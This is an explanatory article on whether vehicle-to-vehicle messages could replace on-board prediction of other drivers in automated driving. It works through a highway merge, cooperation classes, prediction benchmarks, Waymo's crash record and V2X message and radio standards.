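# Vehicle-to-Vehicle Communication in Automated Driving: Can It Replace Predicting Human Drivers?

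## What does an automated car predict, and what could a message tell it?

Vehicle-to-vehicle communication (V2V) is the direct exchange of radio messages between nearby vehicles. A car can use it to send others its position and speed, the path it is about to follow, or a request to make room. An automated vehicle, one whose software does the driving, has to keep estimating what everyone around it will do next. If the other vehicles transmitted their next moves, some of that estimation might be unnecessary.

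Waymo, an American robotaxi company, provides more than half a million rides a week on ordinary city streets, as Sataua reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). On 11 November 2026, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several had entered an active construction closure and another had tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were slowing the traffic. Neither incident was a failed merge. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets, though it still tests on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, ready to take over.

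### Sensing, predicting and planning

Merging onto a highway is a good example of what the software has to do. The US Federal Highway Administration's *Detailed Concept of Operations* (2020) lists about 160 situations in which vehicles might cooperate, and the agency's stakeholders ranked merging first for development.

In this example, an automated car (the merging car) is coming down a slip road, or on-ramp in American usage. Its lane runs alongside the main road for a short distance and then ends. A human-driven car (the main-road car) is slightly behind it in the nearest lane of the main road. The merging car has to get in front of the main-road car or behind it before the lane runs out.

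Waymo describes its system as working in four steps. The software first locates the car by matching live sensor data against a detailed map. It then finds and identifies what is around the car, using cameras, radar (which measures an object's distance and speed) and lidar (which builds a three-dimensional picture from reflected laser pulses). Next, it predicts the many paths each other road user might take. Finally, it plans the car's trajectory, speed, lane and steering.

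These steps need not be separate programs. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a design in which one component fuses camera, lidar and radar data into objects and learned numerical summaries. A second component, built on a language model that can also read images, handles rare scenes such as a vehicle on fire. Both feed a single decoder, which predicts the behaviour of other road users and generates the car's own trajectories. A separate onboard layer then checks those trajectories. So a radio message could serve as another sensor reading, replace a forecast, or limit the plans available to the car.

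### What the merging car has to guess

Sensors measure a car's current position and speed well, but where it will be a few seconds later depends on what its driver does. Suppose the main-road car is doing 30 metres per second (108 km/h). Over four seconds it will cover 120 metres if the driver holds that speed, 108 metres if the driver slows at 1.5 metres per second squared, and 128 metres if the driver speeds up at 1 metre per second squared. These positions span 20 metres, more than the length of an articulated lorry, and all are consistent with the same initial radar reading.

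That spread comes from uncertainty about whether the driver will let the merging car in. Some drivers slow down, some hold their speed, and some close the gap. The driver may also move to the next lane, which frees the whole space beside the slip road, so the speed estimate hardly matters. If the driver has not yet noticed the merging car, there may be no decision for a sensor to measure or a radio to transmit.

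ETSI's *Intelligent Transport Systems (ITS); Vehicular Communications; Manoeuvre Coordination Service (MCS)* (2024), a study by the European telecommunications standards body, attributes the uncertainty to things an observer cannot see: the route the other road user has selected, the vehicle's physical capabilities, and the driver's habits and sense of comfort. Road users compensate by driving more slowly and waiting for larger gaps, so the road carries traffic less efficiently.

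How cautiously the car drives depends on how its software uses its predictions. In the simplest approach, the software first forecasts p(Y), the probability of each possible future Y of the surrounding cars, and then looks for a path that is safe under that forecast. But the forecast ignores what the merging car will do. In dense traffic the software may find no safe gap, so the car waits at the end of the slip road. Roboticists call this the frozen robot problem. People get around it because they know that others react to them. A driver can edge towards the lane and see whether the car behind drops back.

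A planner can imitate this if it replaces p(Y) with p(Y | X), the probability of Y given that the merging car follows path X. This is circular, because the prediction now depends on the plan, which itself depends on the prediction. *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (Mustafa, Bouzidi and colleagues, 2026) solves this by sampling. The planner draws many candidate paths for its own car. For each one, a model trained on recorded traffic generates, step by step, several ways the surrounding cars might respond. The planner scores every outcome for progress and collision risk, gives the best-scoring candidates the most weight in a blended plan, carries out only the first step, and then starts again. In simulation, this was safer and more efficient than predicting first and planning afterwards.

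Mustafa and colleagues point out that letting the forecast depend on the plan can make a car drive too aggressively, because the planner may rely on others to react and get out of the way.

*Situation-Aware Interactive MPC Switching for Autonomous Driving* (2025) shows how much a guess about another driver can change the outcome. In its simulation of a car merging from a slip road, the controller, which plans a short way ahead and keeps replanning, accelerates the car briefly at 0.6 seconds to test how the other car responds. The other car yields, the software quickly becomes more confident that its driver is cautious, and the merging car goes in front at its intended speed. With the same road and the same other car, controllers that did not probe in this way remained uncertain about the driver and merged behind.

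An automated car can accelerate briefly to test whether a human driver will yield, but this is slightly risky and uses time and road, both of which are limited on a slip road. The survey *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the merge as a short-horizon problem in which the automated car must estimate how willing human drivers are to yield while their intentions are only partly visible. With V2V, the car could ask directly by radio. The survey treats this version of the merge as a coalition game, in which the cars choose their moves together to raise a shared score.

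### Automated is not the same as connected

V2V covers messages between vehicles. Vehicle-to-infrastructure communication (V2I) covers messages between vehicles and roadside equipment such as traffic signals. V2X includes both, as well as messages between a vehicle and anyone else on or beside the road who has a compatible device, such as a pedestrian or cyclist.

A connected vehicle sends and receives such messages, and an automated vehicle drives itself. A vehicle can be either, both or neither, though people often confuse the two terms. A family car with a V2X radio and a human driver is connected but not automated, a robotaxi that relies only on its own sensors is automated but not connected, a self-driving car with a V2X radio is both, and an ordinary car is neither.

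The Federal Highway Administration separates automation from cooperation in a grid, with levels of automation on one axis (from 0, where a person does all the driving, to 5, where software can drive everywhere) and classes of cooperation on the other. The grid has entries even for cars with no automation, because their drivers already cooperate. Brake lights show what a car is doing now, a turn signal shows what the driver plans to do, and a hand signal can settle who goes first. V2X adds detail and range, and it can work when a lorry blocks the view.

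Being connected is also a matter of degree. In its study of manoeuvre coordination, ETSI counts a vehicle as unconnected if it lacks the capabilities needed for that service. By that standard, a car that only broadcasts its position could be connected for one purpose and unconnected for another.

### Four classes of cooperation

The usual vocabulary for what vehicles might do with messages comes from J3216, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Cooperative Driving Automation* (2025), published by the engineering standards body SAE International. SAE first issued J3216 in May 2020 and last revised it in April 2025. The definitions do not depend on any particular radio technology.

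FAME's *CDA cooperation classes* (2025) explains that J3216 has four classes of cooperative driving automation (CDA), A to D, each involving more cooperation than the one before. FAME contributes to an EU-funded dictionary of such terms, which reproduces the definitions from the 2021 edition of J3216. Each class has a motto and a version of the merge.

| Class | Motto | In the merge | Open to a car with a human driver? |
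|---|---|---|---|
| A, status sharing | "Here I am, and here is what I see." | The main-road car sends its position, speed and braking | Yes |
| B, intent sharing | "This is what I plan to do." | The main-road car sends the path it plans to follow | Yes |
| C, agreement seeking | "Let's do this together." | The merging car asks the main-road car to let it in | No |
| D, prescriptive | "I will do as directed." | A roadside controller directs the main-road car to open a gap | No |

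Status sharing improves the starting point of a prediction. The merging car learns the main-road car's speed directly, even if a barrier hides that car from its sensors. The main-road car can also report on other vehicles. FAME's *Status-sharing cooperation* (2025) gives an example in which a vehicle transmits its own speed and that of the vehicle in front. But the 20-metre spread calculated above came entirely from what the driver might do next, so even a perfectly accurate report of the current state does not narrow it much.

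Intent sharing gives a car direct information about where other vehicles plan to go, which it would otherwise have to predict. In the Federal Highway Administration's version of the merge, vehicles broadcast the path they intend to take for at least the next 15 seconds. Main-road cars that receive the merging car's planned path speed up a little if they are slightly ahead of it, or slow down a little if they are slightly behind.

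The sources differ on how much sharing a plan achieves. The definition in FAME's *Intent-sharing cooperation* (2025) allows receivers to use a shared plan to "augment prediction". ETSI goes further and holds that a transmitted trajectory can replace the receiver's internal prediction of the other vehicle's movement. However, a shared plan does not commit the sender to following it. The plan also depends on the sender's own guess about what the merging car will do, so it may change once that car starts to move over. ETSI adds that the sender has to know its own position. A position error can place the sender in the wrong lane, and then even a precise plan misleads the receiver.

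According to FAME's *Agreement-seeking cooperation* (2025), intent sharing covers only "What I plan to do", while agreement seeking can include "What I want you to do". In ETSI's scheme, the merging car sends both the path it is following and the path it is requesting. The main-road car's software checks whether the requested path conflicts with its own. If it does, the software works out how much giving way would disadvantage it, then either accepts and sends out a changed path of its own, or refuses. The probing controller used its accelerator to find out whether another car would give way, whereas here the other car replies explicitly. Agreement seeking excludes cars with human drivers because the software that replies must also have the authority to carry out its answer.

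In prescriptive cooperation, the receiver cannot decline, because there is a prior understanding that it will obey certain senders in certain circumstances. According to FAME's *Prescriptive cooperation* (2025), those senders may be transport authorities, or a fleet's operations centre directing its own vehicles. SAE International's *Cooperative Driving Automation (CDA) Feature* (2024) describes a prescriptive merge directed from the roadside and includes a test procedure for simulators and test tracks. The same roadside equipment could also work by consent. In ETSI's highway merge, a roadside unit only suggests that the main-road car make room, and if that car keeps its right of way, the merging car slows down and waits for another chance. This merge belongs to class C rather than the prescriptive class because the receiver may decline.

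A vehicle in any of the four classes still has to watch the road with its own sensors. Under the definitions of intent sharing and agreement seeking, every party is expected to drive competently whatever the others do. In ETSI's account of a negotiated lane change, the car moves over once its own sensors have confirmed the gap. SAE International also states in the scope of J3216 that nothing in the document should suggest that driving automation needs cooperation to be safe. It presents cooperation as a way to improve safety and traffic flow, which leaves open whether an automated car can merge well enough without it.

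### Three questions in one

Whether messages can replace prediction depends on who is in the main-road car, and on whether that car has a radio. ETSI notes that a vehicle in automated mode keeps to its navigation plan unless something unexpected happens, that a human driver may depart from the plan by choice or by mistake, and that pedestrians and cyclists are harder still to pin down. Add the radio, and there are three separate questions:

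1. Can messages replace the prediction of connected automated vehicles? Here software has already computed a path, and the vehicle can transmit it.
2. Can they replace the prediction of connected human drivers? The car can transmit its speed and its turn signal, but the plan is in the driver's head.
3. Can they replace the prediction of road users who send nothing? These include pedestrians and cyclists without a device, most older cars, and any automated vehicle without a V2X radio. Whatever a message says about them has to come from someone else who has seen them.

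## How well do automated cars predict people without messages?

The merging car already uses its own sensors to predict where the main-road car will be over the next few seconds, a task engineers call trajectory prediction. A radio message would have to improve on that prediction or replace it. Modern predictors learn to forecast road users' movements from recorded traffic, and researchers compare them on public benchmarks.

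### What goes in and what comes out

*Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a forecasting model that Waymo built for research. The model's listed inputs are the tracks of nearby road users (their position, heading, speed and size over the past five seconds), a map that represents the road as short line segments, and the recent state of the traffic lights. They do not include radio messages from other vehicles. Because this is a research model, its inputs don't show what Waymo's cars on the road can receive.

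The model builds the future in small steps, much as a language model builds a sentence word by word. At each step it assigns a probability to every movement in a fixed list and draws one movement for each of eight road users. Those movements join the history, and the process repeats until the forecast reaches 11 seconds. If S is the scene and A_t is the set of movements that the eight road users make at step t, then

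p(A_1, …, A_T | S) = p(A_1 | S) × p(A_2 | A_1, S) × … × p(A_T | A_1, …, A_{T−1}, S)

The model draws the eight movements independently within each step, but each draw depends on the earlier steps, so the movements can still influence one another over time. If the main-road car slows early in a run, the merging car can pull ahead a moment later.

Joint prediction assigns probabilities to whole scenes, such as one car taking a gap while another waits. Separate forecasts might instead give each car a 60% chance of taking the gap, which is impossible if only one fits. Joint prediction can also supply p(Y | X), the forecast that depends on the car's own plan, because the software can select the runs in which its own car follows path X.

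Repeated runs give different futures. Baniodeh and colleagues draw 64 and group them into 12 representative paths, each with a probability.

Those probabilities are hard to learn because each recording contains only one future, as Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mode-as-Sequence*. A driver who let someone in might just as plausibly have kept going, but the training data never include that outcome. The common training method corrects only the guess that came closest to what happened. Predictors trained this way tend to produce near-copies of one path, with probabilities that barely distinguish them. Zhou and colleagues instead make each guess depend on the ones before it, so that later guesses cover possibilities the earlier ones left out.

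### How researchers score a forecast

Average displacement error (ADE) is the distance between the forecast and actual positions, averaged over all the time steps. Final displacement error (FDE) is the distance at the last step only. A predictor usually offers several guesses, and the benchmark counts only the closest. With K guesses, where y_t^k is the position in guess k at step t and x_t is the actual position,

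minADE_K = the smallest value, over the K guesses, of (1/T) Σ_t |y_t^k − x_t|

minFDE_K = the smallest value, over the K guesses, of |y_T^k − x_T|

On Argoverse 2, a public benchmark of recorded city driving, the miss rate is the share of cases in which no predicted path ends within 2 metres of the road user's actual final position.

Take the merge again. The main-road car is doing 30 metres per second, and its driver in fact slows at 1.5 metres per second squared, so the car covers 108 metres in four seconds. Suppose a predictor offers three guesses:

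| Guess | Probability | Error at 1 s | 2 s | 3 s | 4 s | ADE | FDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds speed | 0.6 | 0.75 m | 3 m | 6.75 m | 12 m | 5.6 m | 12 m |
| Slows at 1 m/s² | 0.3 | 0.25 m | 1 m | 2.25 m | 4 m | 1.9 m | 4 m |
| Speeds up at 1 m/s² | 0.1 | 1.25 m | 5 m | 11.25 m | 20 m | 9.4 m | 20 m |

The predictor scores a minADE of 1.9 metres and a minFDE of 4 metres. This counts as a miss because even its closest guess ends more than 2 metres off. Its most likely guess was 12 metres off. So the standard score gives full credit for a path with a predicted probability of only 30%. Argoverse 2's main measure corrects for this slightly by adding (1 − π)² to the final error, where π is the probability of the closest guess. Here that adds 0.49, for a score of 4.49.

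### Benchmark results

In the Argoverse 2 benchmark, a model forecasts the next six seconds of motion from the previous five. Knoche, de Geus and Leibe (2025), in *DONUT*, report an average error of 1.16 metres in the final position for the best of six guesses, with a miss rate of 14%. Zhou and colleagues (2026) report 1.26 metres and 14%.

The most likely guess does much worse. In the Knoche paper, it ended 4.06 metres from the true position on average. Knoche and colleagues reasonably consider average error a poor measure, because if a car is equally likely to turn left or right, the guess with the lowest expected error is that it stops in the middle of the junction. Their miss rate doesn't favour that guess, but the most likely guess still missed 54% of the time.

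Knowing which of the six predicted futures will happen would reduce the error from 4.06 metres to roughly 1.16 metres. The predictor usually has about the right path on its list but often ranks another one higher. A message that identified the right path would help a great deal, provided that the sender had already chosen it.

Predictions are less accurate when two road users affect each other. Entrants in the 2025 Waymo Interaction Prediction Challenge had to predict both road users correctly in the same forecast. Zhou and colleagues won with an average final error of 1.69 metres and a miss rate of 38%, averaged over several forecast horizons. An older baseline scored 5.03 metres and 78%. On the same dataset's task for single road users, a closely related version of the winning predictor had a miss rate of about 12%. Part of the difference arises because a joint forecast has to be right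 about two road users at once, but merging requires this kind of forecast.

### Where the large errors are

Most recorded driving is easy to predict. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) reports that in many scenes in Waymo's public dataset, the self-driving car reaches its destination without anyone having to yield or coordinate. For a harder test, the researchers ranked 10,000 scenes by how often the car's path crossed someone else's and kept the top 200, which include merges and busy junctions.

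*Driving, Fast or Slow?* (2026) shows the same unevenness in prediction errors. The study added a correction to three existing predictors. The correction changed almost nothing on the easiest 60 to 70% of scenes, because the predictors were already strong there. The improvement came in the fifth of scenes with the largest errors. An average over all scenes is therefore a poor measure of how well a car predicts in the situations where information from another driver would help most.

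Some of the worst prediction errors involve information missing from the tracks. *SAIL* (2026) traces its extreme failures to missing or barely visible context, such as a hidden obstacle or a vehicle that brakes abruptly. In one case, the model forecast that a car would drive on, but the car stopped at the stop line. The model in *Differentiable Semantic Meta-Learning Framework for Long-Tail Motion Forecasting in Autonomous Driving* (2025) forecast forward motion for a car that reversed on a two-way road. The driver had presumably already selected reverse gear, which a radio message could have included. The same paper finds high risk in left turns at junctions, where the turning car's path conflicts with many others, although its model handled the example shown.

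Emergency vehicles cause a different problem, because they change how everyone else drives. *SIREN-Bench* (2026) tests predictors on seven types of encounter with them. The best learned predictor had an average error of 1.88 metres, while assuming that every vehicle keeps its current velocity gave an error of 1.44 metres. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the learned predictors, because they had trained on ordinary highway and city driving and the researchers tested them without retraining. But a robotaxi will also meet situations that its training data barely cover.

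Lane changes and merges depend on the driving style of the person just behind the gap. *An Intention-Driven Lane Change Framework Considering Heterogeneous Dynamic Cooperation in Mixed-Traffic Environments* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes software for inferring that style. The software computes six statistics from the recent motion of that driver's car, including average speed and variability of acceleration, and labels the driver aggressive, normal or conservative. It then combines the label with the current distances and speeds into a cooperation score between 0 and 1.

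With this score, the software made the same choice as the recorded driver, to change lane or stay, in 96.98% of samples. That is less impressive than it sounds, because the dataset comes from only 307 lane changes on one Californian freeway, and always answering "stay" would match about 69% of its samples. The figure also measures agreement with the driver who was changing lane, so it doesn't directly measure how well the software predicted the driver behind.

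### Too cautious or too bold

In the merge example, the three guesses place the main-road car at 112, 120 or 128 metres after four seconds. If the merging car has to stay 25 metres clear of it, a cautious planner allows for every guess and treats everything from 87 to 153 metres as closed, which is 66 metres of lane. A planner that knew the exact path would close only 50. By six seconds the guesses span 36 metres and the closed stretch grows to 86, which is how the frozen robot problem arises.

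A bold planner plans only for the most likely prediction, that the other car will be at 120 metres, and aims to merge behind it at 95 metres. But the driver has slowed, and the car is at 108 metres. The gap is 13 metres, less than half a second of travel at that speed, and it is still shrinking.

No planner setting removes this trade-off. *Prediction-aware and Reinforcement Learning based Altruistic Cooperative Driving* (Valiente, Razzaghpour and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of overtaking a slow car whose driver may suddenly change lane. The automated car can be sure of avoiding that crash only by not overtaking, and by the same reasoning, requiring complete safety would rule out driving at all.

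In simulations by Waymo's researchers, the planner draws 128 candidate paths for its own car and picks the one closest on average to all the others, with a bonus for paths that get further along the route. A larger bonus makes the car more assertive. Baniodeh and colleagues adjusted the bonus so that every model they compared was about equally assertive. They then counted a 30-second scenario as failed if the car caused a collision or got much further or much less far than the human driver had.

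Models trained with more computing power failed less often. Changing the bonus mostly trades overly cautious failures for overly bold ones, whereas a better model can have fewer failures overall. Waymo's researchers count excessive caution as a failure, although crash statistics don't include it.

### The record on the road

Waymo publishes by far the most data on driverless taxis. Through June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares their crashes with those expected from average human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. It reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or worse, and 82% fewer with any injury (0.67 per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers).

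The breakdown by crash type is more useful for judging prediction. Over that distance, human drivers would have had about 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, and Waymo had 15. For injury crashes with pedestrians, the figures are 93 and 7. The difference is much smaller for front-to-rear crashes, with 169 for human drivers and 88 for Waymo, and these make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes.

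These are company figures, but Waymo bases them on crash reports that federal rules require, and it publishes the list. Waymo also reports that the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* accepted an earlier analysis of 56.7 million miles that likewise found 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, released an outside check in July 2026. In *Rise of the machines*, a preprint submitted to a journal, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the descriptions of reported crashes and kept those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 such crashes over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. Its rate was 1.28 per million miles, 68% lower than the human rate of 4.06. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco,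 but 3% higher in Austin, where it had just two crashes.

In the same study, Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did. They were hit from behind 40% less often, but that estimate is uncertain enough that there may be no difference. In 28 of the 64 crashes, the Waymo car was already stopped. Better prediction does little to protect a stationary car with nowhere to go, but a warning to the approaching driver might do more if that driver's car could receive it.

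Several limits apply to these numbers:

- Both comparisons leave out freeways, where 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes happened in the areas that IIHS studied. The highway merge, the situation in which prediction looks hardest and cooperation most useful, is therefore outside the evidence.
- About half the Waymo cars in the IIHS crashes were empty, so fewer people were there to be hurt. This flatters injury rates more than crash rates.
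- The human average includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Teoh and colleagues defend it as a fair picture of how people actually drive, but add that beating it does not make a deployment "safe".
- The results cover Waymo alone. Other operators publish little or no mileage, so nobody can calculate comparable rates for them. Zoox, for example, had 53 reported crashes in the federal data that IIHS used, with no distance to divide them by.

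Where the cars drive also matters. According to Quartz (2026), analysts object that the cars keep to urban roads mapped in advance. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that Waymo is expanding to at least 15 US cities and that its cars keep encountering situations for which they have no set response.

### Is on-board prediction enough?

The case for relying on prediction is strong. Waymo reports over 90% fewer injury crashes both at intersections and with pedestrians, where a car has to anticipate what others will do, and its cars were driving among ordinary human drivers. A better predictor also helps from the day a company installs it, because it doesn't depend on anyone else buying a radio.

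However, a low crash rate doesn't necessarily mean that automated cars predict people well. The software can't be drunk or distracted by a phone, and a car that reacts quickly, keeps long gaps and brakes early can avoid collisions even when its forecasts are poor.

The crash comparisons also leave out the drawbacks of the cars' patience. A robotaxi that waits 20 seconds for a gap that a human driver would have taken has a perfect safety record for that junction, as does one that stops at the end of a slip road. Judging efficiency would require figures the comparisons lack, on delay, abandoned manoeuvres, and how often other drivers had to brake or go around. Judging cooperation would require another missing measure, such as how often a robotaxi makes room for someone else. The comparisons support the claim that Waymo's cars are safer than average drivers on the streets they serve, but they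 don't show whether the cars could merge as smoothly as people do.

Better models may close some of that gap. Baniodeh and colleagues found that forecasting error kept falling as they increased training compute, but the curve showed signs of flattening. They suggest that the model may be approaching the randomness that remains given its inputs, or that it may be limited by the data and by what the sensors pass on, but they don't determine which. If the remaining error comes from that randomness, a bigger model with the same inputs won't reduce it, and only new information will.

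In the same study, the model predicted the path of Waymo's own test car more easily than the paths of other vehicles. The researchers attributed this to having exact data on the test car's state, free of sensor noise. Status sharing would provide similar data about nearby vehicles, so the result hints that it could improve prediction. The comparison is imperfect because Waymo's trained safety drivers were driving the test car and may drive more predictably than the public.

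Valiente and colleagues note that even exact data on a car would not reveal what its human driver intends. Control schemes for connected traffic allow for this. In the merge described in *Teaching Cars to Drive* (Tzortzoglou and Malikopoulos, 2025), connected automated cars exchange their planned paths, but they still predict how every human-driven car will move and replan whenever one strays too far from its prediction.

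## What do connected vehicles send, and how does it reach the others?

Connected vehicles mostly broadcast their position in short, standardized messages, which any compatible radio within range can receive without first setting up a connection. The standards also let a vehicle include its planned path, the information the merging car most needs, but don't require it.

Most of this traffic falls into five families. The table's classes come from J3216: status sharing (A), intent sharing (B) and agreement seeking (C).

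| Family | US name | European name | Class | How often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Basic Safety Message | Cooperative Awareness Message | A, or B if it includes a path | 10 a second in the US, 1 to 10 in Europe |
| Hazard warning | Flags in the Basic Safety Message, plus roadside messages | Decentralized Environmental Notification Message | A | When something happens, then repeated |
| Signal timing and road layout | SPaT and MAP | SPATEM and MAPEM | A for the current light, B for its timing | Typically 10 a second for timing, 1 for layout |
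| Shared objects | Sensor Data Sharing Message | Collective Perception Message | A | Up to 10 a second |
| Manoeuvres | Maneuver Sharing and Coordination Message | Maneuver Coordination Message | B and C | When a plan changes or a request is open |

### Status messages

The Basic Safety Message gives a car's position, speed, heading, acceleration, braking and size. An optional second part can add details such as which lights are on and how sharply the car's path is curving.

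In Europe, how often a car sends messages depends on how it is moving. Under ETSI's *Cooperative Awareness Service* (2026), a car sends at least one message a second and at most ten. Between those limits, it sends a new message when it has moved more than 4 metres, turned more than 4 degrees or changed speed by more than 0.5 metres per second since the last one. A car at a steady 30 metres per second covers 4 metres in 0.13 seconds, so it sends about seven messages a second. If it brakes at 6 metres per second squared, its speed changes by 0.6 metres per second in a tenth of a second, so the rate rises to ten.

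Every European message from a vehicle must include an identifier, the type of vehicle, its latest position and its fast-changing data. Vehicles send slower-changing data less often. They send the state of their lights about every half second and their wiper status about every ten seconds.

The optional fields matter more for prediction. A car may report how far the driver is pressing the brake and accelerator pedals, at a recommended interval of half a second. It may also send a predicted path, at a recommended interval of just under a second, or sooner if the path changes in a way that could be critical. ETSI does not define the driving conditions in which a car can predict its own path. In a car with a human driver, the predicted path is more a forecast than a plan, though the car has pedal and steering data to base it on.

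Messages from vehicles with special roles can carry extra fields. An ambulance can request the right of way, and a safety car can announce a speed limit or a ban on overtaking, which comes close to prescriptive cooperation. Receivers treat such a message as invalid unless the sender's security certificate permits that specific request or announcement.

### Warnings, signals and shared objects

Vehicles send hazard warnings when something happens, not at a fixed rate. *Vehicular Cooperative Maneuvers* (Häfner, Ott and Schmitt, 2023) gives two examples: a traffic jam that starts just beyond a bend, and an emergency stop several vehicles ahead, with lorries blocking the view. Both warnings describe the present, so they count as status sharing, but they arrive before any sensor on the receiving car could detect the hazard. Häfner and colleagues add that these warnings go to a human driver. No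 automated manoeuvre relies on them alone, and cars at least check them against their other sensors.

Traffic lights send one message giving the current colour of each light and when it will change, and another describing the layout of the junction, so that a car can work out which light applies to its lane. ETSI's *Infrastructure Services* (2026) is the current European specification for both. SAE International classifies the colour as shared state and the timing as shared intent. In an example from FAME, an automated car uses the timing to adjust its speed as it approaches, which avoids an emergency manoeuvre at the light.

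Messages from traffic lights can almost completely replace predictions of signal timing. A light on a fixed cycle follows its program, so a car that receives the timing doesn't have to guess. A light that adapts to traffic is harder to predict because it may end its green early or late, so its message gives a range of times.

Shared-object messages describe what the sender's sensors have detected. ETSI's *Collective Perception Service* (2023) specifies the European version, and *UPER bit incompatibility of different ANS.1 Compilers* (Neumann, 2024) lists the message's five containers. Two describe the sender, one for a vehicle and one for a roadside unit. The others cover the sensors, the region they observe and the objects they have found. The region helps a receiver tell an empty stretch of road from one the sensors did not observe.

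These messages can be small. *VALISENS* (2025) describes a test bed in Dresden where reporting 81 objects ten times a second took 33 kilobytes a second, or about 40 bytes per object in each report.

### Manoeuvre messages

A planned path fits most naturally in a manoeuvre message. SAE's *Application Protocol and Requirements for Maneuver Sharing and Coordinating Service* (2023) is the first edition of the American standard. Europe is further behind. ETSI's scheme, in which a car sends both its planned path and the path it is requesting, comes from a pre-standardisation study published in 2024.

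The SAE message makes the planned trajectory optional, as does Release 2 of the Cooperative Awareness Message, according to *Importance of Intent-Sharing for V2X-based Maneuver Coordination* (Molina-Masegosa, Avedisov and colleagues, 2025). A car could therefore comply with the SAE standard and ask another car to make room without sending its planned trajectory for the meantime.

Plans change more slowly than positions, so vehicles can send them less often. In the simulations by Molina-Masegosa and colleagues, each vehicle broadcasts its planned path when the path has changed significantly or when more than a second has passed since its last broadcast. Requests are more urgent, so a vehicle repeats them every 100 milliseconds until it gets a reply or a second has passed.

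### How the radios share the air

All of these messages compete for the same narrow band of radio spectrum. Two technologies for sharing it have developed side by side.

DSRC, which Europe uses in a version called ITS-G5, is based on Wi-Fi, and its radios take turns in much the same way. Before sending a message, a car's radio checks whether another radio is transmitting. If the channel stays quiet for about a ten-thousandth of a second, the radio transmits. If the channel is busy, the radio picks a random number, counts down from it only while the channel is quiet, and transmits at zero. The random number makes it unlikely that two waiting cars will start at the same moment.

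Receivers don't acknowledge broadcasts, so the sender never learns who received them. Messages can also be lost when two cars are too far apart to detect each other's signals and a third car is between them. If both find the channel quiet and transmit at the same time, the car in the middle may receive neither message.

C-V2X comes from the mobile-phone standards, but its direct mode needs no cell tower. The LTE version, named after the 4G phone technology it derives from, lets vehicles reserve their places in advance:

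1. The radios take their time from satellites and divide the channel into slots one millisecond long, each split into several frequency blocks.
2. Each radio keeps a record of which blocks other vehicles have used and reserved over the past second.
3. It rules out blocks that others have reserved and whose signal is strong, narrows the rest down to the quietest, and picks one of those at random.
4. It then uses the same block every 100 milliseconds for 5 to 15 messages. After that it either keeps the block or picks a new one.

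Reservations prevent many message collisions, but the ones that remain tend to repeat. If two cars pick the same block, their messages collide again 100 milliseconds later, and again after that. Two cars that pick different blocks in the same millisecond miss each other's messages, because a radio can't receive while it is transmitting. This continues until one of them switches to a different millisecond, which can take a second or more. *Exploiting Repetitions and Interference Cancellation for the 6G-V2X Sidelink Autonomous Mode* (2026) measures this problem with the wireless blind spot probability, which is the chance that two vehicles receive nothing from each other during a given window. One remedy is to send several copies of each message.

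The 5G version still uses reservations but handles messages of irregular size and timing better. It also lets a vehicle address one other vehicle or a small group. The receiver can then confirm that a message has arrived, and the sender can repeat it if not. Confirmation is useful when one car asks another to open a gap, but it makes little difference to a status broadcast, which a newer one will soon replace.

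DSRC and C-V2X devices can't decode each other's messages because they encode data into radio waves differently and divide time differently. Two cars from different makers could drive side by side with working radios, and neither would detect that the other was connected. A car can carry both radios, and a roadside unit could relay messages between the two systems, but Häfner and colleagues consider it unrealistic that they will coexist in one region.

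The US has chosen C-V2X, but vehicles that use different versions of it may not be able to communicate with each other. In *Use of the 5.850-5.925 GHz Band* (2024), an order from the FCC, the American communications regulator, the company Autotalks says that Releases 14, 15 and 16 of the mobile-phone standards don't work with one another. Release 14 is the LTE version, and Release 16 introduced the 5G one. The FCC declined to require any particular release and expects the industry to make its equipment compatible. The Institute of Transportation Engineers told the FCC that LTE equipment would probably stay in use even after the 5G version became dominant.

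### Range, delay and loss

In Dresden, *VALISENS* recorded status messages from more than a kilometre away, with an average one-way delay of 3 milliseconds and a maximum of 5. A car at 30 metres per second moves 15 centimetres in 5 milliseconds. The range and delay are best-case figures, from about 2,700 messages sent with a clear line of sight.

Neither radio has a decisive advantage in range. In tests by Utah's transportation department (UDOT), both substantially met the range requirements. C-V2X's range varied less from test to test. Units that ran both radios at once lost no significant range.

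Obstacles do more damage, and the effect is hard to guess from the map:

- At built-up junctions, according to *Channel Measurements and Modeling based on Composite Environmental Factor* (2026), two vehicles can lose their direct line and regain it within a few tens of metres. At 50 km/h that is two or three seconds of driving. Large vehicles block the line as well as buildings.
- A trial with an automated shuttle, *Empowering Autonomous Shuttles with Next-Generation Infrastructure* (2024), lost more shared-object messages at a stop where glass windows stood between the shuttle and the roadside unit. A second stop, with a concrete block in the way, had less loss.
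- *Measurement-Based Performance Evaluation of SmartRSUs with Heterogeneous Antenna Architectures for V2X Communications* (2026) compared three roadside units on the same roads. A commercial unit kept its connection even in some places with no direct view, while a unit with built-in antennas lost the most messages and covered the smallest area.

The last of these results suggests that part of the technology's apparent limit comes from where the antenna is mounted.

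Sending messages through the ordinary mobile network gives more even coverage. *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* (2026) found that a 5G network performed consistently throughout the test area, whereas DSRC worked only near roadside units, where its loss was low and stable. Two cars with their own radios can communicate directly, so they don't need to be near a roadside unit.

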